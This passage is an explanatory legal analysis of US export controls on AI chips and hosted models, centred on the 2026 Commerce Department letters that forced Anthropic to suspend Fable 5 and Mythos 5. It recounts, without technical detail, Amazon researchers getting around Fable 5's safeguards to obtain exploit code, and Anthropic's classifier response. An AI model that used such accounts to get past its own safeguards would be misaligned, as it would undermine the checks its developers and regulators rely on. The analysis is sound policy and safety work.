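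The rule can also apply to chips that left the United States long ago. Suppose a data centre in Ireland buys chips for European customers and later rents a large number of them to a Chinese company. The owner or operator can need a licence for that change of use. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that this holds even if the present owner had no part in the original sale. Companies also cannot rely on the EAR's usual allowance for foreign-made products with a small share of American content.

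Data centres that already provided such services have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". This is stricter than the 31 May guidance, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told legitimate operators that they did not have to stop using their advanced chips until further notice.

BIS defines "significant" by total processing performance, or TPP, a measure of how much arithmetic chips can do. The threshold is an aggregate TPP of 12,000,000. A chip's TPP is roughly the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers:

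1,980 × 8 ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

A data centre therefore crosses the threshold when it gives these customers access to more than about 760 H100s, or to a smaller number of newer, faster chips. Spreading the work over several sites does not avoid the threshold if the sites form "linked data centers", which share resources and balance workloads as a single system.

The rule probably doesn't cover a Chinese company that pays to use a model hosted in Virginia through an API. BIS regulates exports, reexports and foreign transfers of chips, and an American provider that buys chips and uses them in the United States does none of these. The agency's summary of the rule also refers to overseas data centres.

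The position is less clear when the provider runs the model in Ireland. Each request makes the chips there do work for the customer, which could count as indirect access to computing power. BIS says it wants to prevent the use of such computing power for "training or running" advanced models, so the rule is not limited to companies that train their own. But BIS refers to computing power in its summary and to chips and servers in its press release, and it doesn't mention APIs or answers in either. An API customer cannot choose what program the chips run. She also has no particular set of chips whose TPP could be added up, because the provider handles her requests on the same machines as everyone else's.

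The rule is better read as not covering ordinary purchases of a model's answers. Few customers would come near the threshold anyway, since they would need to occupy the equivalent of several hundred H100s. A provider that reserved a thousand H100s in Ireland to run its model for one Chinese company would have a much weaker argument that the rule does not apply, even if the customer received only answers. BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster says companies should comment on the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites.

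## What changes when access widens from a vetted group to everyone

American export controls can still apply to a hosted model after it becomes generally available. The EAR stops covering weights once they are published, but a developer can sell access worldwide while keeping its weights secret. Often, no specific restriction applies to access even before it widens. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) points out that no export restrictions applied to access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 before the June letter. The letter covered both models, although Fable 5 was generally available and Mythos 5 was not.

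### What counts as published

The present definition of "published" dates from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016). Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software is published once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". "Unclassified" means the government has not made it an official secret, which is rarely an issue for a commercial model. The definition covers both technology and software, so it doesn't matter here whether model weights count as one or the other.

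The public must be able to get the material itself. The section's examples are open subscriptions, public libraries, conferences that anyone interested can attend, and websites open to the public. An author can also send unpublished work to editors, conference organisers or researchers doing fundamental research, if the author intends it to become public once accepted. The list begins with "such as", so other routes can count too.

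Material counts as published only if the people who get it are also free to pass it on. A manufacturer that gives a manual to ten thousand customers under confidentiality agreements has not published it.

Information can count as published even if people have to pay for it. Under older guidance in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), sellers of software and databases needed no licence if the price did not exceed the cost of production and distribution. The current section has no price limit, and information sold by subscription counts as published if the subscription is open to anyone who wants to "obtain or purchase" the information.

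BIS has made two exceptions to the exclusion for published material. Some published encryption software stays under the EAR until its developer meets further conditions. Files posted online also stay under the EAR if someone can load them straight into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool to make certain firearms or their frames. BIS could try to write a similar exception for some published weights, but it would probably face a constitutional challenge, since the Harvard Law Review essay describes the exclusion as an expression of First Amendment values.

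### One model offered in four ways

Suppose a developer in California has a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. The developer first offers hosted access to forty companies that maintain widely used programs, so they can fix flaws before attackers find them. Later it sells access to anyone with a payment card, then adds a free version, and finally posts the weights online.

The weights are unpublished during the preview. The developer chooses the forty partners and gives none of them a copy. The route for unpublished work might help a developer that planned to publish its weights and first sent them to academics for comment, but it does not help when the preview leads only to a hosted service, because the developer doesn't intend to make the weights public.

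Selling access to everyone publishes only what subscribers receive, though it looks more like publication because anyone can subscribe. A company that sells weather forecasts to anyone publishes the forecasts but keeps the program that computes them secret. Similarly, the California developer's customers receive answers. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the government over the June letter. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) quotes the company's complaint as claiming a "contractual right and license to access and use" Fable 5. A right to use a model does not give the customer a copy to pass on.

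The model's answers are harder to classify, because each one goes privately to a single customer and the model may word the next one differently. But if the model would give the same machining procedure to anyone who asked, the developer could argue that it had made the procedure available to the public, much like a database open to every subscriber. The developer can't make that argument during the preview, so general availability could change the status of some answers without changing that of the weights. The argument is weaker if the developer filters such answers or if only an elaborate jailbreak produces them.

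The export-control result is the same whether access is free or paid. The University of Washington's *Publicly Available (EAR)* counts anything on a public website "with no access controls" as publicly available. The web page of a chatbot that requires no account might meet that description, but access controls still protect the weights on the server. A free phone app for the chatbot could also qualify once its developer had dealt with the encryption rules, since the Bureau of Industry and Security uses free apps as an example of publicly available software. But the app only sends prompts and displays replies, so publishing it does not publish the model.

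Posting the weights on a public website publishes them if anyone can download them and pass them on. The weights may not count as published if the developer approves each download or forbids people to share their copies. Terms that limit only how people use the model are less of a problem, because the definition of "published" concerns restrictions on dissemination.

Publication also covers only the version that the developer posted. In its encryption guidance, BIS says a product is not publicly available merely because it incorporates public open-source code. By the same reasoning, if a company fine-tunes published weights and does not release the result, the fine-tuned weights are unpublished.

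### The argument that wide access is publication

The Harvard Law Review essay takes a different view of the June dispute. It calls section 734.7 a "plausible out" for Anthropic because the section excludes widely disseminated software.

The Commerce Department's own theory, that API access releases the model, strengthens this argument. If using a model reveals it, a provider that lets anyone use the model has arguably revealed it to the public, and if using it reveals nothing, there was no release. Either way, the provider of a generally available model seems not to need a licence to give access.

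The government can reasonably answer that revealing something to many people is not the same as publishing it, as with the manufacturer's ten thousand manuals. A model's customers have no copy of it, so they cannot freely pass it on. "Widely disseminated" is also the essay's paraphrase, and the regulation requires public availability without restrictions on further dissemination.

The usual reason for excluding published material from export controls is that foreigners can get it anyway. That reason also does not apply to a hosted model, because the provider can withdraw it from everyone.

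Fable 5 and Mythos 5 show another problem with the argument that opening a hosted model to the public publishes it. According to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, they share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use and Mythos 5 has fewer. If opening Fable 5 to the public published that underlying model, it also published the core of Mythos 5, which only a small vetted group could use. The better reading is that the public received access to Fable 5 and nobody outside Anthropic received the model through it. The argument may still help in court as a reply to the department's theory of release, but it is a weak general account of section 734.7.

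### Encryption and the mass market

Unlike section 734.7, the American encryption rules have an intermediate category for products that are on sale to everyone but not published. In 2002, BIS first allowed companies to export mass-market products with keys longer than 64 bits to most destinations without a licence, after a 30-day review (Federal Register, 2002). BIS later replaced the wait for most of these products with a registration and yearly reports (Federal Register, *Encryption Export Controls*, 2010).

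A mass-market product is one that anyone can buy from stock, without restriction, in a shop or online. Users must also be able to install it without much help from the supplier, and its cryptography must be hard for them to change. After classification, the software moves from ECCN 5D002 to 5D992, and the national security and special encryption controls no longer apply. It stays under the EAR while the company sells it, but can leave the EAR if the company makes it free to download.

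The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *§ 740.17 Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)* allows most other encryption products to be exported under a licence exception. Companies can export less sensitive products immediately, but must send BIS a yearly list, due by 1 February, of the products they have classified themselves. For more sensitive products, they must submit a classification request with technical details and wait 30 days. They can then export unless BIS has refused the request or put it on hold. For most products, they can supply customers in listed favoured countries as soon as they have submitted the request.

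For some of the sensitive products, the company must also report sales twice a year, with recipients' names and addresses. It sends these reports to BIS and to a coordinator at Fort Meade, home of the National Security Agency. A company needs a new classification if it changes a product's cryptography, but not if it only issues a patch.

A similar scheme would suit the California developer's preview. The developer would submit a request to BIS describing the model, admit partners in favoured countries at once and most others a month later, and report partners' names every six months. A version with an important new ability would need another request. BIS would learn what the model could do and who was using it without having to approve each partner.

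General availability, however, would do little to ease the controls on this model. Under License Exception ENC, encryption products that can attack or disrupt networks always need a classification request and half-yearly reports. Neither these products nor certain products that automatically analyse network vulnerabilities and adapt in real time can qualify as mass-market, however many people buy them. The exception is unavailable for either kind if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the product against a computer system without its owner's permission.

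BIS relaxed its controls on ordinary encryption as sales widened, but kept a closer watch on products that could be used for attacks. That closer watch is the more relevant precedent for a cyber-capable model. The encryption rules are still only a precedent, because License Exception ENC covers encryption products that companies export, and mass-market status assumes that customers install the product themselves.

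### Intrusion software and its defenders

The controls on hacking tools depend mainly on who receives the tools and why. These controls centre on "intrusion software", which Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls* describes as software designed or modified to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections while it extracts or changes data.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first proposed much stricter controls. Its draft in the Federal Register (2015) would have required a licence for every destination except Canada, with almost no exceptions. Security companies objected, and the United States went back to the other Wassenaar members to negotiate narrower wording. BIS finalised the present version in *Information Security Controls* (2022).

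The main software entry, ECCN 4D004, covers software "specially designed" or modified to generate, deliver, or command and control intrusion software, according to Akin Gump's *New Controls on Cybersecurity Items*. Related entries cover equipment for the same purposes (4A005) and technology for developing intrusion software (4E001.c).

4D004 does not cover intrusion software itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security explains in its *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) that exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw, are EAR99, even if they also generate, control or deliver other intrusion software. Military exploits may come under the State Department's rules instead. This limits the theory that a model's answers are controlled technology, because a finished exploit may need no licence even though an explanation of how to develop it could fall under 4E001.c.

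The California developer's model probably isn't 4D004 software if it is a general-purpose model that happens to write exploits well. A version trained further for that purpose would be closer to qualifying, because the entry also covers modified software. Even then, hosting would matter. A security professional asked BIS about testing overseas clients' defences with software run from a server in the United States. BIS replied that this is not an export and that the EAR do not control services. His situation is not identical, because he ran the software himself, whereas a model's customers give it their own instructions. But BIS's answer is more useful here than its older opinions on cloud computing because it concerns hacking tools.

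The control in 4E001.c does not apply to technology in the model's answers when someone shares it for vulnerability disclosure, which means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it or analysing the flaw with them. It also does not apply when people exchange necessary information with those responsible for dealing with a cybersecurity incident. In both cases the technology would normally be EAR99.

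The forty partners fit these carve-outs well because they maintain the programs that the model examines. If the model shows a Finnish partner how an attacker could exploit its own code, the partner can use the explanation to fix the flaw. BIS also allows a researcher to disclose an exploit privately to a foreign vendor, even if neither intends to publish it.

Once the model is generally available, the same explanation may go to a student who isn't responsible for the code. BIS says that sharing information for general research does not qualify if the recipient isn't responsible for fixing the problem. The developer would then need another basis for sending the answer, unless it could show it had already published the information.

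The provider could often rely on License Exception ACE, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 740.22 Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*. It would need no licence to send the answer to the student in Finland, but it would need one for a private researcher in China unless the answer is for vulnerability disclosure or incident response. The same researcher could receive the answer without a licence while working in the United States, because the exception generally allows deemed exports to people who aren't acting for a government. The exception doesn't cover exports to the most heavily embargoed countries, such as Iran and North Korea.

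Banks, insurers, civil hospitals and subsidiaries of American companies get better treatment. A bank in Shanghai could receive the explanation even if the Chinese state owned it. Government users in a long list of countries generally cannot, although some national cyber-response teams can. "Government" includes utilities in which the state holds at least 25 per cent of the voting shares. A developer might want a partly state-owned electricity company as a defender in a preview, but the company could need a licence where a bank would not.

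The exception also does not apply when the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that the recipient will use the item to interfere with a computer system without authorisation. During the preview, the developer can ask each partner which systems it plans to test. It cannot do that with millions of customers, although it may learn from its logs that a particular customer is attacking someone.

Widening access can create licensing problems that a preview for defenders avoids. The precedent supports controls based on who uses the model and for what purpose, which a provider can apply much more easily to forty companies than to everyone.

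### The four stages compared

BIS can send an is-informed letter before or after a hosted model becomes generally available, because the unpublished weights remain subject to the EAR. Mayer Brown explains that the power in section 744.22(b) covers only items subject to the EAR. It therefore does not cover published weights. Whether such a letter can also restrict access to a hosted model depends on the dispute over release.

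BIS could also replace letters with a general rule. Mayer Brown suggests that the agency could use the temporary 0Y521 category to set a common threshold for all developers once it has identified the technical parameters that concern it. Such a rule could cover a model already on sale to the public, as long as its weights were still secret.

Control is much harder to restore once a model's weights are published. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that open weights have escaped export restrictions because containing them is impractical once they are public. A new exception to section 734.7 might make some later exports illegal, but it would not retrieve copies that people abroad already had. With a hosted model, the provider can still cut off access. The public went 18 days without access to Fable 5, according to Rasser (2026)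 in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*.

The table applies American law as it stood in early December 2026.

| How the developer offers the model | Are the weights published? | Is access a release? | Can BIS require a licence by letter? | Can the government restore control later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted preview | No | Probably not of the model, though an answer may release technology | Yes for sending the weights abroad; disputed for access | Yes, and the provider can cut off one partner at a time |
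| Paid hosted service open to all | No, even though anyone can subscribe | Same as for the preview | Same as for the preview | Yes, but the provider may have to cut off everyone |
| Free hosted service | No; the price makes no difference | Same as for the preview | Same as for the preview | Yes, but the provider may know very little about its users |
| Downloadable weights | Yes, if anyone can download them and pass them on | Downloaders get the weights themselves, but the EAR do not cover published weights | No | Only through a new rule, which would not recall existing copies |

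## The 2026 US licence letters to Anthropic

### How an is-informed letter works

An is-informed letter privately imposes a licence requirement on one company. The name comes from part 744 of the EAR, where several rules let BIS "inform" an exporter that particular exports now need a licence.

Just Security reports that the Commerce Department has fairly regularly used its power over exports linked to weapons of mass destruction to send "is-informed" letters to American exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment. The letters required licences for dealings with particular companies, mainly in China. Nvidia received such letters about some of its products as recently as 2025, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. The government keeps the letters secret but often follows them with broader public restrictions.

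The department used section 744.22(b), which deals with foreign military intelligence, against Anthropic. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021) introduced the military-intelligence controls, and its *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* contains the present text. BIS must tell the company which "specific exports, reexports, or transfers" need a licence. It must also believe there is "an unacceptable risk" that the item will reach a military-intelligence use or user connected with one of the listed countries. Section 744.22 does not require BIS to disclose its evidence, warn the company first or set an end date.

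The requirement binds the company as soon as BIS informs it. To keep exporting, the company must apply for a licence through BIS's online system and mention the letter in the application. The June requirement was to last until BIS revised or rescinded it in a later letter, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*.

The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement through an is-informed letter without the approval of the State, Defense and Energy Departments, but all three join it in reviewing licence applications. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, explained this difference to a House committee in July, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

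### The letter of 12 June

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations helped it test Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the launch, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

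Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of those safeguards. Rasser writes that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that the letter followed within about 24 hours. Anthropic received it on Friday 12 June at 5:21 pm Eastern Time. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by Spencer Fane, a law firm that later represented one of Anthropic's customers against the government.

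Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter and addressed it to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's report, quotes the main sentence as requiring "an individually-validated license" (permission for a particular transaction) before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of either model. The requirement applied to every destination and to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic did not comply.

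The letter also covered deemed exports, so Anthropic needed a licence to share the models with its own foreign staff in the United States. Lutnick made no distinction between engineers who worked on the weights and customers who used the models through a website. It is doubtful that a customer's access is an export, but Anthropic complied with the letter before disputing it.

### Why Anthropic shut off everyone

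The letter did not bar Americans from using the models, but Anthropic cut off their access because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Anthropic would have needed to know each user's citizenship and immigration status. Blocking all foreign internet addresses, which give only an estimate of a customer's location, would still have left the Indian engineer in Ohio with access that now needed a licence. Checking passports would have wrongly identified green-card holders as foreign persons.

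Business customers made the task harder still, because a company that builds a product on Anthropic's API may have foreign employees or foreign customers, and Anthropic may never deal with them directly. Anthropic could not have collected and checked documents for all these people in 90 minutes.

Anthropic therefore disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone and kept its other models running. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access to systems it was still evaluating, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Anthropic said it had deployed the commercial model to hundreds of millions of people.

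Later in June, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. HSF Kramer presumes Anthropic did this to comply with the letter. With reliable data of this kind, a provider could obey a similar letter by cutting off only foreign persons. Americans would keep their access, but excluding everyone else would also have fewer drawbacks for the government.

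### Two accounts of the bypass

The administration has explained its concern only in general terms. Lutnick warned in the letter of an unacceptable risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models or obtain them by diversion. Section 744.22(b) calls for this finding, but he gave no facts to support it. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports the administration's view that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* mentions a possible fear that a China-linked group would exploit the bypass, but the claim rests on anonymous sources.

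At the July hearing, Kessler would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had contacted the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said this was the job of another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models.

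Anthropic's account became more detailed over the 18 days. On 12 June it said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that a demonstration had turned up a few minor software flaws that were already known. By 30 June it had reviewed Amazon's report with the government and Amazon, and it acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

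Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and China's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and weaker Anthropic model, could produce the same exploit demonstration. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, had already written to the government in support of Anthropic's position.

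These tests are good evidence that the results in Amazon's report gave attackers very little they could not get elsewhere, but weaker evidence about what else the same method might have unlocked. That was a reasonable worry, because Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, and only the safeguards keep the public from the more dangerous abilities. Anthropic says the method exposed none of those abilities and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. Anthropic had a large commercial interest in this conclusion, but neither Lutnick's letter nor Kessler's testimony included a test result against it.

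Even if the government judged the bypass correctly, a ban on foreign persons was an odd remedy. Under the letter, Anthropic could lawfully have given Fable 5 to an American criminal who wanted to try the same method, but not to a British researcher who wanted to help repair the safeguards. The letter stopped all misuse of the bypass only because Anthropic could not carry out the narrower ban that Lutnick had ordered.

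### A military-intelligence rule applied to the world

Lutnick cited two authorities for the letter, section 744.22(b) of the EAR and a provision of the Export Control Reform Act, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1).

Section 744.22 applies to a short list of countries: Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and those in two further groups that include Iran and North Korea. It is aimed at the intelligence and reconnaissance organisations of armed forces, such as Russia's GRU. A licence requirement for every foreign person is much wider.

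The text does leave some room for a wide requirement. The section covers Russian military-intelligence users "wherever located", and BIS can act on a risk of diversion, which often runs through a country that nobody suspects. A GRU officer could, for example, open a Fable 5 account through a front company in Cyprus or buy a stolen one in Texas. BIS also has to show only that the item may reach such a user, not that the model would help to build or run a weapon. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities give the finding of risk a factual basis.

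However, the section allows BIS to require a licence for "specific" exports because of that risk. A requirement covering every export to every foreign person is hard to describe as specific, and it is hard to see how the UK's AI Security Institute posed such a risk. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for a worldwide requirement on these grounds. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the two models made possible.

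The application procedure fits just as poorly. Under section 744.22, an applicant must tell BIS everything it knows about the item's military-intelligence use or user. If Anthropic had applied on behalf of a programmer in Toronto, it would have had nothing to report. BIS then reviews the application with a presumption of denial. That presumption is sensible for a request from the GRU, but it would have made the licence requirement close to a ban for the programmer.

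The second authority, section 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls without a list of countries, but the government must first identify the technology through the Export Control Reform Act's process for emerging and foundational technologies, which includes a period for public comment. The departments involved must consider how far the technology has developed abroad, and whether a control would slow its spread or harm its development in the United States (FindLaw).

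Congress attached the interim control power to technology already "identified" through this process, and BIS had never put general-purpose models through it. That weakens the argument Lutnick could make that an interim control by nature comes before the full process has finished. Kessler told the House committee that the letter had no interagency review and did not need one. This is a fair reading of section 744.22(b), which mentions no other department, but it is much harder to defend for section 4817.

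Section 4817 also bars the Secretary from using it to control any technology described in section 1702(b) of the same title, which includes the Berman Amendment's protection for "informational materials". Congress thus applied to section 4817 controls a limit that the Harvard Law Review essay treats as present in sanctions law but absent from the EAR. If a model's answers are informational materials, the Secretary would have trouble using section 4817 to keep them from foreign readers.

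Section 744.22(b) is therefore the stronger of the two grounds, but it would better support a narrower letter. BIS could have required a licence only for customers in the listed countries and any others it had some reason to connect with military intelligence. Even that letter would have depended on the disputed view that access to a hosted model is an export.

### Mythos 5 returns first

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily after the shutdown. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide the model to the entities listed in the letter's Annex A and their foreign employees. It could also give its own foreign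 employees access. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

Anthropic described the approved entities as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Under the exemption, Anthropic no longer had to know which of these organisations' employees were foreign. The exemption did not cover Project Glasswing partners that were not listed in the annex.

Fable 5 stayed under the original requirement. Mythos 5 therefore came back first, despite having fewer safeguards. That order makes sense if the department was mainly worried about diversion, because officials could examine a list of named organisations but not each of Fable 5's customers. The distinction made less sense inside Anthropic. A Canadian employee could now work on Mythos 5 without a licence, but the letter did not exempt her work on Fable 5, although the two share one underlying model.

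### The commitments of 30 June

Lutnick withdrew the remaining requirements on 30 June, in a letter to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists the three commitments that he recorded:

- to detect and address security risks proactively;
- to cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
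- to report malicious activity to the government.

Anthropic published a longer set of promises the same day. Before it launches a model that advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it will give designated government partners early access to the model and its safeguards, along with staff to help test both. It will tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its reports on attackers before publishing them. It also promised to provide computing power and dedicated teams for joint research, and to work on a voluntary industry-wide standard.

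The company had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. It stops the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, and Anthropic's older model Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests instead. The classifier also makes Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought this of the old safeguards, its view is hard to reconcile with an emergency order over their weakness.

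Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 to customers on 1 July, starting with its own website and products, and promised to restore it on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds as soon as it could. Although the licence requirement was gone, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over which other domestic and foreign partners could use Mythos 5.

Lutnick reserved the right to impose the requirement again "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane notes that he set no criteria and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. The commitments are also loosely worded, and their detailed terms are not public. "Malicious activity", for example, could mean an attack on a power grid or a teenager's attempt to get into a school's computers. Anthropic therefore has good reason to report more than it must, and to consult the department before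 doing anything the department might dislike.

### Twelve questions from Congress

House members Sam Liccardo, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Ted Lieu, two from each party, had written to Lutnick on 18 June. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026), asked twelve questions and requested answers by 26 June.

The members asked for every legal authority behind the order, the factual basis for the risk of military-intelligence use, and an explanation if the department had skipped the process in section 4817. They also asked who had tested the models, whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, and whether the department had judged all developers by one standard. Finally, they asked when officials had first raised their concern with Anthropic and whether they had given the company a chance to fix the problem voluntarily.

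The remaining questions were what would persuade the department to grant a licence or rescind the requirement, who would decide, and whether other developers should expect letters too. The second and third letters settled the matter for Anthropic but gave no criteria that another company could use.

Kessler testified in July that there had been no interagency review and that he expected the government to write more rules on how developers launch frontier models. For now, he pointed to the voluntary testing framework in Executive Order 14409. He added that BIS could restrict the spread of a model whose developer stayed outside the framework, and that companies now knew this. Because of that threat, the framework is voluntary mainly in name. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration increasingly makes major policy through private letters to single companies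 instead of public rules that apply to everyone.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Anthropic never challenged the letter in court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued on 23 June in the federal court in Washington. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion told the court that it had lost its most important development tool overnight and would not be able to recover business lost to competitors in the meantime. It asked the judge to set the letter aside and said it would seek a preliminary order blocking enforcement during the case.

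Legion argued that no statute gave the Commerce Department this power, citing the Berman Amendment and the major questions doctrine. Under that doctrine, courts expect Congress to have clearly granted a power of great economic and political importance before they accept that an agency has it. Rasser considers the major questions argument Legion's most consequential, because the doctrine was central to the Supreme Court's February 2026 decision striking down tariffs that the administration had based on emergency powers.

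Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports that Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored international access. The court therefore never decided whether Legion was right, and the case set no precedent. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". If Lutnick sends a similar letter to another developer, that company or its customers will have to argue the question again, probably with only days to do so.

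### Speed, secrecy and published standards

An attacker can use a serious bypass the same day they learn of it, while a public rule takes months. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and chips in the Biden administration, said in *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) that officials spent a year discussing the AI Diffusion Rule alone. Secrecy can also be justified, because publishing the government's evidence might teach others the method or reveal what the government knows about a foreign intelligence service.

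Published standards also have drawbacks. Developers can design models to fall just below a threshold, and thresholds quickly become outdated in this field. McGuire said companies complained about unpredictability under Biden too, because officials kept having to update the controls.

Secrecy achieved little in June. Anthropic announced the order on the day it arrived, and Bloomberg published the letter four days later. Only the department's evidence stayed private, and without it outsiders could not judge whether the order was proportionate. The silence also encouraged suspicion about the government's motives. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after the company refused to allow some military uses of its models, and Just Security notes speculation that the government was singling the company out. A published finding might have answered that suspicion.

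The argument from speed is better, but it justifies the first few days more easily than all 18 days. McGuire said he could not tell whether the problem needed a fix within half a day or left time for discussion. He also worried that other developers might conclude that a letter was inevitable once somebody found a flaw in a powerful model. That fear could discourage investment even if BIS never sent another letter.

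Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have begun to draft a common way to score jailbreaks. The draft criteria are how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's own tests, the June bypass would score very low on the first criterion. A government could use such a scale to explain why it acted, but letting developers do the scoring alone would be unwise.

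Rasser proposes a review process that would keep the speed but remove most of the secrecy. Congress would create an independent agency that could review an acute threat within 72 hours and then issue a temporary order. The agency would have to publish unclassified findings and make a written determination within 30 days, and an order would lapse if it missed its deadline. Courts could review the result. Remedies would depend on the severity of the problem. A narrow jailbreak might require a patch and closer monitoring, while more serious ones could lead to restricted access or a temporary suspension.

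Three days is very little time to test a frontier model, which developers examine for months before launch. Rasser answers that the agency would check one specific claim against results it already held from a pre-launch review. This would require a mandatory review of up to 30 days for every such model, and Executive Order 14409 expressly avoids mandatory review. It would also require many more staff. CAISI has about 30 people and has received roughly $30 million since 2024.

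A graded scheme like this would have suited the June dispute far better than an export licence did. Licences control who may receive an item, but Amazon had reported a weakness in how Fable 5's safeguards worked. The settlement consisted of a better classifier, more testing and more reporting, none of which depends on a customer's nationality. Under this scheme, officials could have ordered Anthropic to build the classifier and left the models running in the meantime, unless they could show that the danger was too great to wait.

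## How the vetted group is chosen and approved

Weeks before the Commerce Department's letter of 12 June, Anthropic and the White House disagreed about who should have access to Anthropic's strongest model. The EAR contain no procedure for choosing a vetted group, so developers wrote their own rules and officials objected informally when they disliked the result. An executive order of 2 June offered developers a way to choose partners jointly with the government, but did not state most of the criteria.

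### Choosing partners for Project Glasswing

Anthropic proposes the members of Project Glasswing. The project began in early April 2026 with roughly 50 organisations, which used Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model than Mythos 5, to search their own code for flaws. By June they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity.

In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic says that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic. It estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This favours companies and nonprofits whose software many others depend on, along with suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic chose its second group after several weeks of work with existing partners, the security industry, maintainers of open-source software and the US government.

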